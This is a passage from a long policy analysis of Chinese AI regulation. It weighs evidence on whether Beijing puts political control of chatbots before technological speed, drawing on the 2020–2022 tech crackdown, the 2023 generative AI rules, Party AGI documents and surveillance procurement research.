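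Politics was only part of their case. Chinese researchers told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, though the gap has since narrowed a great deal. Their article identified 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips. CSET, where Toner worked, stresses in its notice of the article that Chinese models depended heavily on American research and technology.

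Toner and her co-authors made a much more modest claim than Eva_B. They compared the burdens on the American and Chinese industries and concluded that even if new rules slowed American companies, China did not look ready to surge ahead, though its industry might "yet turn a corner". They didn't say that the Party had no interest in AGI, or that it would shut down a strong model. Their conclusion would hold even if the Party very much wanted the best AI in the world but was bad at writing rules that let companies build it.

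Their article is also hard to reconcile with the idea that China would hold back whatever the United States does. They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leader did. If they were right, China's pace depended a good deal on America's, and political caution in Beijing was only part of the reason China was behind.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

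Both essays came out soon after a state crackdown had badly damaged some of China's most successful private companies. People who think control comes first see the crackdown as the best evidence that the Party will accept heavy losses for the sake of control. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter post from 2023, cites it alongside the draft chatbot rules to argue that China "doesn't prioritize AI leadership at all costs". The post quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought China was "perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." in favour of systems that serve the state more reliably.

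The crackdown began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company that had grown out of Alibaba. Ant was about to sell shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai in what would have been the largest stock-market debut ever, valuing the company at more than $310 billion. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising China's financial regulators for stifling innovation. Xi then ordered a halt to the sale, and the Shanghai exchange suspended it on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start.

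Next, in December 2020, the market regulator began to investigate how Alibaba treated merchants on its shopping sites. In April 2021 it fined the company a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The regulator found that Alibaba had forced merchants to choose between its platforms and its rivals', according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021).

The case of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, is the closest to that of chatbots because the CAC handled it. The agency had urged Didi to delay its New York listing and check its data security first, because it feared that foreigners might get access to the company's data. Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced an investigation, and it soon had the app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi lost $38 billion in market value within a month. It left the New York exchange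 in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion.

In July 2021 the government also shut down for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Fortune's *China’s new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits* (2021) reports that the new rules barred tutoring companies from making a profit, selling shares to the public or taking foreign capital, and that New Oriental, the largest of them, lost 70 percent of its market value in a few days. Its founder, Yu Minhong, later wrote that the company's revenue had fallen by 80 percent in 2021 and that 60,000 employees had lost their jobs, according to the South China Morning Post.

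In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared cities with many school-age children to cities with fewer. They estimate that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months and reduced value-added tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan over eighteen months.

The crackdown wiped out more than $1 trillion in market value across the technology sector. That figure overstates the Party's loss, because it measures what shareholders lost, and some of them were foreign funds. Lost jobs and taxes are a better measure of what the state gave up, and those losses were also large. As anyone who runs a Chinese AI company knows, the crackdown showed that China's leaders can seriously harm a profitable industry within months, and that neither the companies nor their investors can stop them.

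### How far the precedent reaches

The officials who led the crackdown had several motives, and political control was not always the most important. Alibaba's rival JD.com had complained since 2015 about the practices that led to the fine, and European and American regulators were pursuing their own technology giants at the same time. The central bank had worried about Ant's lending before Ma's speech, and in September 2020 it issued draft rules to bring companies like Ant under its supervision. The official reasons for the tutoring ban were affordability, fairness and pupils' workload, according to the New Zealand Embassy in Beijing's *China launches education industry reforms, November 2021* (2021).

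These motives are hard to separate from politics in China. The online lender Ezubao had earlier defrauded more than 900,000 people of nearly 50 billion yuan, and victims protested across the country. For the Party, a financial collapse is also a political danger. But if every serious social problem counts as a threat to political control, the claim that control comes first fits almost any policy, so it predicts very little about AI.

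The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that Chinese policy swings sharply because power is concentrated among a few top leaders who are chronically short of information. If so, the precedent is weaker in another way, because those leaders may not have known how much damage the crackdown would do when they began it. The tutoring study fits this account. The government encouraged arts and sports training while it banned academic tutoring, yet arts and sports businesses shrank as well. If leaders didn't foresee such losses, the crackdown doesn't show that they would knowingly accept them, and they might avoid similar losses next time. Regulators had begun to ease off by the middle of 2022.

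The companies also angered the state in ways that AI developers have not. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that other Chinese technology companies were as large and influential as Alibaba, but their founders did not disappear from public view as Ma did in 2020. The commenter thought the main difference was that these companies deferred to Beijing. Didi had gone ahead against the CAC's wishes, and the agency accused it of feigning compliance. This suggests that the Party punishes defiance more reliably than size or power. If so, a company that submits its model for testing and corrects the faults has much less to fear.

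Above all, the state targeted these companies' lending, retail contracts, passenger data and school lessons, and punished none of them for building frontier models. Zhang says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the crackdown also helped the state steer investment towards "hard tech", which includes semiconductors and other fields it considers strategic. The government had named AI as such a field in 2017. In sacrificing tutoring companies, the leadership may have been clearing the way for industries it valued more, and Zhang describes its treatment of AI since then as rather lax.

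The crackdown is therefore good evidence that the leadership will accept heavy losses in industries it considers dispensable or unruly, but weak evidence that it would do the same in an industry it believes it needs.

### What this reading predicts

If Beijing puts political control before speed, officials should choose control when the two conflict. Suppose a Chinese company has a model that would match the best American one but keeps failing the political questions. The regulator would make the company wait, even if the delay set the country back by months. There should be signs of such delays, or of models made noticeably worse to pass, that a shortage of chips can't explain.

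Officials could put political control first and still relax many of the rules. They might cut paperwork, shorten reviews or drop the demand that all training data be true, because none of these changes gives up political control. But we would not expect them to waive the ban on subversion, or the tests that enforce it, in response to China falling behind. If they did, it would be strong evidence against the view that political control comes first.

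A political scandal would be another test. If political control comes first, officials might not order the shutdown that Eva_B expected, but they should at least suspend a leading model after a serious slip until the company fixes the problem, however much that hurts the industry. If popular models often gave forbidden answers and officials only asked for corrections, the most natural conclusion would be that the Party doesn't find such answers very threatening.

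Toner, Xiao and Ding make the more modest claim that Chinese companies face heavier regulation than American ones and that moderate American rules would not give China the lead. The first part is easy to check, but the second is harder because Washington has so far relied on a voluntary testing programme, and nobody has seen how China would respond to binding American rules.

The most important prediction for the argument about racing is about which models the Party tries to control. If the Party fears only what the public might read, it can restrict public chatbots and let researchers build whatever they like in private. If it fears powerful models as such, it should also limit their training, their use inside companies and the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Only in the second case would putting political control first keep China away from the frontier.

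## The case that Beijing adjusts control to keep pace

For three months in 2023, the CAC seemed to want control of private research as well as public chatbots. Its draft regulation of 11 April covered "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions", according to the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The Interim Measures, published in July, exempt anyone who develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public. Analysts who think Beijing adjusts control to keep pace start with changes like this one. They argue that the regulator first asked for more control than China could sustain while it trailed the United States, and then settled for less.

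### What changed between April and July 2023

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
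| Safety assessment | Every public service (Art. 6) | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| After a forbidden answer | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the fault and report it, with no fixed deadline for the correction (Art. 14) |
| Users' real names | Required (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No such ban |
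| Penalties where other laws are silent | Up to termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Up to suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |
| Support for innovation | One article (Art. 3) | Three articles (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |
| Political content | Bans subversion, separatism, harm to unity, and anything that may upset economic or social order (Art. 4) | Keeps the first three, adds harm to national security and image, and replaces "order" with "social stability" (Art. 4) |

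The clause on training data drew some of the heaviest criticism, because no company can check billions of web pages for truth. Read literally, the April wording put a company in breach if its data contained falsehoods, however careful it had been. Under the July wording, a company complies if it has taken effective measures. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict liability towards a negligence standard.

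Some of the other changes were smaller than they look. The draft may already have exempted research implicitly. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that the common English translation of Article 2 is misleading, because in the Chinese sentence everything else is conditional on serving the public. If they are right, the draft never applied to a laboratory that kept its model to itself. They still found the word "public" unclear, and asked whether it covered a chatbot licensed to a single company for its own staff. The July text settled that question in the companies' favour, which gave them more certainty even if it added little new freedom.

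Article 3 of the CAC's April draft already supported innovation by backing home-grown algorithms and frameworks. The final text adds support for chips, shared computing power and public training data, but it gives companies no right to claim that support from the state. The draft's fine was trivial, at most about $14,000, while the market regulator had fined Alibaba 182,000 times as much in 2021. Duan, Cai and Jin warn in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that other laws may still require providers to check users' real names.

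The CAC relaxed the draft rules on accuracy, deadlines and paperwork, but hardly relaxed those on political content, which became slightly stricter. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* points out that the list of banned content gained two items, and that users as well as providers must now uphold the Core Socialist Values. Providers must also report illegal output to the authorities. During an inspection they have to supply data as well as explanations, and Sun and Zeng take this to include the training data itself, where the draft had asked only for descriptions.

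### Who pressed for the changes

The consultation closed on 10 May 2023, and the CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the revisions to comments from legal experts, from research institutes under the industry ministry, and from companies that included Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. They can only compare the comments with the CAC's changes, so the influence of any one company is a guess. In some cases the match is close. For example, seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the safety assessment to services that could shape public opinion, and Article 17 does so.

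The scholars had an argument that suited the Party's own thinking. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe roundtables and articles in which academics suggested softer wording for particular clauses. When the final text appeared, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan published an analysis whose title described failure to develop as the greatest threat to security. On that view, a rule that holds back Chinese AI is itself a security risk, so a security agency would find it much harder to defend.

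The CAC issued the April draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the July text. The NDRC, the planning ministry, signed second. It is responsible for economic growth and has no duty to police speech, so it had good reason to object to rules that burdened a promising industry. Singer and Sheehan add that the order of signatures affects budgets and careers in the Chinese system. They also report that the NDRC began trying to have new regulations assessed for their economic effects, including on business confidence. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gives similar weight to the science ministry, which signed ahead of the industry ministry and the police.

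The order of the signatures may partly reflect protocol. The education ministry signed third, and nobody suggests that it had more say over chatbots than the police did. The fact that the NDRC signed at all is better evidence than the order, because it means the CAC could no longer write the rules by itself.

### A signal to the industry

Angela Huyue Zhang goes further and argues that the Interim Measures help Chinese AI companies, through what they signal as well as what they require. Chinese regulators and judges have wide discretion, and their careers depend on their superiors, so they watch for signs of what the leadership wants. A regulation is a better sign than a speech, because ministries often contradict one another in speeches but several have to agree on a regulation. The final text was much softer than the draft, so investors could infer that the supporters of growth had won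 the argument, and officials could infer that they shouldn't be harsh.

Zhang cites China's E-Commerce Law as a precedent. Its first draft, in 2017, contained eight detailed provisions on data protection. Technology companies lobbied against them, most were dropped, and the industry took the result as encouragement. By 2023 AI investors also badly needed encouragement, because they remembered the crackdown and because the authorities had told Tencent and Ant in February not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

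Zhang also explains that the government would want to be lenient because strict regulation would damage its own interests, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. She concludes that lenient rules might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American companies, which were fighting copyright lawsuits, and European ones, which were about to face the EU's AI Act.

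But Zhang describes a divided policy that is strict about information and lenient about most other things, such as intellectual property. She doesn't claim that Beijing relaxed political control, and she concedes that measures labelled "interim" are a weak promise. Any reassurance the signal gave investors didn't last. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and Singer and Sheehan name regulatory scrutiny among the causes, with slow growth and geopolitics.

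*China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes a retreat more than a strategy. The CAC had rarely regulated a technology over which China was competing so intensely with another country. Its habit of putting security first now clashed with the country's ambitions, while American export controls were already making advanced chips harder to get. According to MERICS, the resulting regulation was one of the most heavily amended in the agency's history. Companies still had to solve what MERICS calls the "political alignment problem" of finding technical ways to keep a model's answers within the Party's limits.

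Zhang's account implies that the leadership chose to be lenient. If MERICS is right, however, the April draft may have been one agency's opening position, and the July text reflects the outcome of a dispute inside the state. In that case it would be a mistake to treat the draft as what "Beijing" wanted before it changed its mind.

Companies kept their influence when officials turned the Interim Measures into numerical tests. The official list of organisations that drafted the 2025 safety standard, translated by CSET, includes DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, Ant and iFlytek, alongside universities and state cybersecurity bodies. DeepSeek helped write the test that its chatbot has to pass. The list doesn't show who wrote which clause, and a company might have joined only to learn the requirements early. Still, engineers who know what a model can do are well placed to argue against a target that no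 model could meet. Large companies may also mind a costly test less than their smaller rivals.

### Confidence and control in four periods

Singer and Sheehan see the softening of 2023 as part of a longer pattern. Chinese leaders loosen control and treat technology as a source of growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong. They also worry less about the economic harm of heavy regulation during a boom. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Chinese caution about AI depends partly on the United States, since leaders judge China's strength against American models.

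The first period ran from 2017 to early 2020. Leaders believed China was behind but could catch up through planning and investment, as it had in 5G networks. Economic growth held at around 6.5 percent. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. The science ministry led AI policy, the CAC played a marginal part, and there was little regulation.

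Control tightened between 2020 and late 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, China published more AI research than any other country, and many in the Party thought the country had caught up with the United States or overtaken it in key areas. Economic growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021. During this period, Beijing cracked down on technology companies, and the CAC became the dominant regulator and wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

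ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. China's economy grew 3.1 percent that year, one of the lowest rates in four decades. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and Chinese companies feared losing access to advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan place the softened Interim Measures and the rise of the NDRC in this period, and conclude that the Party considered economic recovery more critical than "ideological purity".

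Singer and Sheehan date the latest period from the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. China again had reason to feel technologically strong, but its economy remained weak. They say this was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had pushed policy in opposite directions, and they don't predict which will have more influence.

### How well the theory fits

The four periods have only three turning points between them, and the last is unresolved. The other two are a clear tightening and a clear loosening, and each has other plausible causes. The tightening coincided with a campaign against inequality and the Party's hundredth anniversary. The loosening followed street protests against pandemic lockdowns, after which the leadership had reason to relax control over many things besides AI.

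If growth and technological confidence moved together until 2025, nobody can tell which of them drove policy. Singer and Sheehan's figures only loosely support the claim that they did move together. Growth was 6.5 percent in the permissive early years, when leaders thought China was behind. It was only 2.3 percent in 2020, when Xi stopped Ant's share sale, and 5.4 percent in 2023, when the CAC softened its rules. The pattern fits better if one counts the rebound of 2021 or youth unemployment in 2023, but then it depends largely on the choice of indicator.

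Confidence is even harder to measure. Singer and Sheehan infer it in hindsight, largely from how well Chinese companies were doing at the time. For 2020 to 2022 they cite facial recognition, where China led. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and a Chinese leader watching language models could have felt well behind. If the Party had loosened its rules that year, analysts could have cited GPT-3 as the reason. The theory would be easier to test with a measure chosen in advance, such as how Xi describes China's position in his speeches.

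A simpler explanation of the timing is that the CAC writes rules when a new product alarms it. News feeds, deepfakes and chatbots each led to a regulation. The early years may have been permissive mainly because officials had not yet seen what there was to regulate. The CAC also published its strictest draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when China's confidence should have been near its lowest. Singer and Sheehan reply that the regulators first followed their established habits. That is believable, but a theory that allows for delays of unknown length can fit almost any sequence of events.

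Still, something made the CAC retreat within weeks in 2023, and the fear of falling behind explains it better than anything else on offer.

### Mixed signals in 2025 and 2026

Since DeepSeek-R1, Beijing has tightened some controls. Besides the labelling rules, Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management and that some of its employees had surrendered their passports. In 2026 the rules on AI companions unsettled the industry. A Chinese analysis, translated in the ChinAI newsletter's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, describes the large technology firms as "sleepless". Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials have also held private talks since June about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, but have decided nothing.

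This looks like the renewed control that the theory predicts from a confident government, but little of it concerns political speech. The measures at DeepSeek protect secrets, and the rules on AI companions mostly address users' dependence and the protection of minors. Some of the new pressure for control is unrelated to confidence. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of mass unemployment has risen sharply over two years among Chinese AI policy experts, and apparently among senior officials too.

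Approvals of chatbots have meanwhile sped up. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, or about 20 a month in 2024. The total reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, which implies about 43 a month since then. This increase is evidence against the idea that renewed confidence led the CAC to hold products back. It doesn't prove that the tests became easier, because more companies may have applied and many of the newer services may be minor.

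Beijing has also not rushed to pass a general AI law. In June 2023 the government announced plans for one, and The China Project expected a first draft in late 2024. Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars circulated their own version. That proposal, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. According to Singer and Sheehan, the government delayed its plans as part of its general turn towards development and chose to adjust existing rules instead. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* still recorded no comprehensive AI law in China.

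The delay in passing a general AI law fits a government that doesn't want to burden its companies. It fits less well with the prediction that Beijing would want more control again once those companies succeeded, because DeepSeek's breakthrough was already a year old by then. The content controls don't depend on a general law, so the delay doesn't loosen them, and the government can wait because it already has the powers it wants.

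The most direct evidence about motive is a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials fear "second-tier status". In passages that a user posted on the technology news site Slashdot, the Journal attributes this fear to people familiar with the government's thinking. The phrase seems to be the newspaper's paraphrase, and the report doesn't say how senior these people were. Still, it suggests that concern about the drawbacks of regulation persisted after DeepSeek's success, and that a government can be both confident and worried.

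Nobody outside China's leadership knows how strong the leaders feel in late 2026. Hogue-Spears wrote in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the gap with the best American models was closing fast, citing Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Sheehan thinks American companies have regained some of their lead. Under the theory, Chinese leaders would tighten controls if they agreed with Hogue-Spears and loosen them if they agreed with Sheehan.

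### Cheaper rules or weaker control?

Nearly all of this is consistent with the view that Beijing puts political control first. Companies must still pass political tests, so the CAC may have dropped only requirements that heavily burdened the industry and gave the Party little control.

As far as the published rules go, this objection is mostly right. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders were ready to close the gap with the United States "even if it meant giving up some control". But the leaders mainly gave up control over accuracy, paperwork and services that pose little political risk. They kept the ban on subversion, and in February 2024, during the supposedly permissive period, TC260 attached numerical thresholds to the political tests.

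However, the objection doesn't show that China's leaders put control above everything else. If they did, they probably wouldn't allow public chatbots, or let a model pass its main test with a tenth of its answers failing. They accept a small political risk to get a useful product, and in 2023 they relaxed their other demands when those threatened to become too burdensome. So we can't safely infer from the tests' existence that China will accept a large delay to keep them.

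Officials may also have become less afraid of what chatbots might say. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen does less damage than a post that spreads to millions. If the CAC came to agree, it could ease the rules without changing how much it values control or speed.

Neither Zhang nor Singer and Sheehan cite a case in which officials waived a political test, or ignored a failed one, because China was falling behind.

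## The case that control and technical ambition support each other

One explanation for the missing case is that officials have never had to choose between the political tests and keeping up. Some analysts think the Party wants powerful AI partly for control, and that its control helps Chinese companies build such AI. The evidence comes from Party documents, police purchases and industrial policy, and its quality varies widely.

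### General AI under Party rule

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party. Johnson says success would close the gap with American companies and bind the resulting models to Party rule. If Johnson is right, a test that makes models follow the Party line doesn't hold the project back, because the Party never wanted to build models that don't follow it.

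Johnson relies on official documents and speeches from 2017 to August 2025. The table lists the main ones and adds the March 2026 Five-Year Plan, which came out after the article.

| Document or speech | General AI | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Includes "data-driven" general AI models and theory among research topics | World-leading AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 |
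| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | Term absent | None that Johnson quotes |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | "Exploring new paths" towards it | None that Johnson quotes |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence | None that Johnson quotes |
| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | Term absent | Over 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90 percent by 2030 |
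| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Explore development paths" towards it | No date in the sentence on general AI |

The 2017 plan comes closest to setting a frontier target. According to China Justice Observer's (2017) summary, it called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. But these are goals for the country's overall standing, and China could meet them without building AGI.

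Johnson's article treats the milestones in the AI+ opinions as confirmation that the leadership has made AGI a goal, which is much more than the text supports. The opinions, issued by China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), never mention general AI, and their percentages measure how widely people use smart devices and agents. One clause supports basic theory and new model architectures but sets no date or level of performance. China could hit all the numerical targets with models a year behind the best American ones. A later plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated, similarly aims for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

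The Chinese term is ambiguous. Translators at CSET note that Chinese writers who use it usually mean broadly capable AI, not a machine that thinks like a person. Johnson is inconsistent about its use, quoting it from the 2017 plan and then stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. Some of the local evidence also seems to concern general-purpose AI. The more than 300 teams that entered a "general AI" contest in Anhui province were surely applying existing models, not building AGI.

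The Five-Year Plan is better evidence for Johnson's view. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models, so the two terms can hardly mean the same thing. The state news agency Xinhua used the English words "artificial general intelligence" in its report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which puts the start of the ambition nine years later than Johnson does.

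In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the original poster observed that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page plan, but later added that promotions for provincial leaders usually depend on such plans. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and warns against judging China's determination by its vocabulary. In February 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese company that its domestic peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Many American researchers would see that as a step towards self-improving AI, but MiniMax did not describe it that way.

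Xi's speeches are stronger evidence of ambition than any use of the term. In 2018 he urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. According to Johnson, Xi gave equal weight to breakthroughs and applying AI.

Johnson has less evidence that the Party wants to bind general AI to its rule. When Xi asked for "autonomous and controllable" systems in April 2025, he was talking about basic hardware and software, where the phrase mainly means independence from foreign suppliers. The AI+ opinions use the words "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a passage about international cooperation on AI risks. The strongest evidence that the Party wants loyal models is the Interim Measures, which Johnson doesn't discuss.

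Even if the Party wants AI to be both loyal and powerful, it may have to choose between them. Johnson's argument gives the leadership a reason to keep the political tests even if they hold back AI development, but it doesn't show that the tests have little effect on that development.

### Police contracts and innovation

There is good evidence that political control has promoted innovation in one Chinese industry, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts and with the software registrations of 7,837 companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

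The researchers first examined whether unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so they also isolated the unrest that local weather helped to predict. On a day with protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather locally, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This method produced a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

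Next, Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology suppressed unrest. They compared how much effect weather that favoured unrest had in different prefectures. A simple comparison of places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because the police bought more of it where there had been trouble. Such weather had about a quarter less effect in prefectures where the police's accumulated purchases were one standard deviation higher. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the explanation is probably not just that better-run places bought more AI. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent.

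Finally, Beraja and colleagues found that within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The contracts also made companies more likely to begin exporting. The researchers suggest that suppliers benefited from the revenue and from access to police data, which they could use to develop products for other buyers. Facial-recognition companies without contracts did not seem to do worse as a result.

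The researchers count new products, and acknowledge that most were small inventions that did little to advance the frontier. They also can't tell whether facial recognition drew talent or money away from other kinds of AI. If it did, the Party's demand for surveillance could have slowed Chinese work on language models while it sped up work on facial recognition.

### Why chatbots may be different

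Police want facial recognition software to identify people accurately, and so do banks that use it to check customers. When a supplier improves its software for the police, the banks get a better product too.

The state was a customer in Beraja and colleagues' study, but under the Interim Measures it is a regulator. Songhe, the imaginary chatbot company, receives neither money nor data from the CAC for passing the content tests. It has to pay for the question banks, reviewers and extra training itself, and most of its customers have no use for a chatbot that gives the official account of Chinese history.

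The tests might still bring a technical benefit. To pass, Songhe has to make its model refuse some questions but answer closely related ones. A bank might pay for the same skill to get a chatbot that explains mortgages but never recommends a particular share. Political control could therefore make Chinese companies unusually good at steering models. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the facial-recognition study provides no evidence for it.

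The state may also become a large customer for language models. In its AI+ opinions, the State Council asks for more AI in "public security early warning" and in governing the internet, including the precise identification of information. Models that understand text well would suit both censors and companies that sort customer complaints. If officials buy enough of them, suppliers could benefit much as the makers of facial recognition did. But the state can buy censorship tools without restricting what Songhe's chatbot tells the public, so such a benefit wouldn't show that the content tests themselves help.

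Eva_B's 2023 essay cited China's strength in surveillance research as a sign that the Party wanted narrow, dependable AI instead of AGI. Beraja and colleagues' findings are compatible with that view, since a government can buy a lot of facial recognition technology and have little interest in general AI. This makes it harder to use the study to predict a Chinese push for AGI.

### A protected home market

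Control might also help Chinese companies by keeping foreign competitors out. Beijing can block foreign chatbots under the Interim Measures, and it had kept ChatGPT off Tencent's and Ant's platforms before the measures existed. A Chinese start-up also couldn't build a public chatbot on an American open-weight model that hadn't been filed with regulators, because filing was required for any model borrowed from another developer.

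This much is documented, but the benefit to Chinese AI is conjecture. The argument is that people who might have used ChatGPT use Chinese chatbots instead, and that their fees help pay for the next model and their conversations help improve it. Nobody can observe how many users Chinese companies would have lost in an open market. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China at launch, so Chinese companies would have had some protection from it even without Beijing's help. Protection can also make companies complacent, although competition among Chinese developers is probably too fierce for that.

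The argument also explains the blocking of foreign chatbots much better than it explains the political tests. Beijing could keep ChatGPT out and still let Chinese chatbots say whatever their makers liked. Because the tests apply to domestic and foreign companies alike, using them to exclude foreign chatbots may be easier to defend than an open ban on American products. But if Chinese companies valued the tests as protection from foreign competition, they should have welcomed strict ones. Baidu and others instead asked the CAC to soften its draft rules in 2023, so they may have wanted the protection without the tests.

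The market argument may also apply to buyers inside the Chinese state. A city official who puts a chatbot on the city's website may damage their career if it insults the leadership. An approved model offers some protection, because the official can point out that the CAC accepted it. Clear tests might therefore make officials and state-owned companies more willing to use AI, and their spending would help the developers.

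American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* comes close to this argument, claiming that Shanghai can build local rules for deploying AI because Beijing has already settled how to govern algorithms. The timing only partly fits, since by the essay's account Shanghai passed its AI law in 2022, when Beijing had rules on recommendation algorithms but none on chatbots. The essay gives no figures on whether approval makes officials more likely to adopt a model.

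Officials may not need much reassurance anyway. According to American Affairs, they win promotion through visible achievements in favoured industries, and cities compete for AI companies by paying 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. In July 2025 Xi complained that too many provinces were developing the same industries, including AI. This enthusiasm suggests that fear of political mistakes hasn't paralysed local government, though being willing to invest in AI isn't the same as being willing to release a chatbot to the public.

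One clause of the AI+ opinions covers government procurement and improvements to the filing system. This suggests that the State Council sees filing as part of the conditions for adopting AI, but the clause doesn't link approval to a greater willingness to buy. The documents show that Beijing restricts chatbots and subsidises AI at the same time, but they don't show that the restrictions make the subsidies work better.

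### When a control proves costly

The adjustment theory and the mutual-support theory predict different responses when a political control demonstrably slows frontier work. In the earlier example, a company's model would match the best American one but keeps failing the political questions. If Beijing adjusts control to keep pace, we would expect officials to relax the tests or exempt the company. If officials see loyalty as part of the goal, we would expect them to keep the tests and help the company pass, for example by paying for research on how to steer models.

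Keeping the tests would also fit the view that political control comes first. The help matters because leaders who want AI that is both politically compliant and among the most advanced would try to reduce the delay, while leaders who merely put control first could accept it.

The CAC retreated on some of its rules in 2023 but kept the ban on subversion. This doesn't settle whether Beijing puts political control before speed, because nobody had clearly shown that the ban was holding back the best models.

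A conflict over open-weight models may come sooner, given the reported talks about restricting foreign access to the best ones. But in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing models openly. Such restrictions would show how much inconvenience the leadership is willing to impose on its best developers, but their purpose would be to keep technology from foreigners, not to control what chatbots tell Chinese users.

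## What a costly rule can show about a government's priorities

People who infer China's priorities from its content controls assume that a government shows what it values by what it gives up. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. In its simplest form, someone who picks one thing over an available alternative must consider it at least as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that many choices depend on what people expect to follow. Someone who picks one sweet over another probably just likes it more, but someone who picks a university course may be thinking of the job it leads to. An observer who doesn't know what they expect can't tell what they want.

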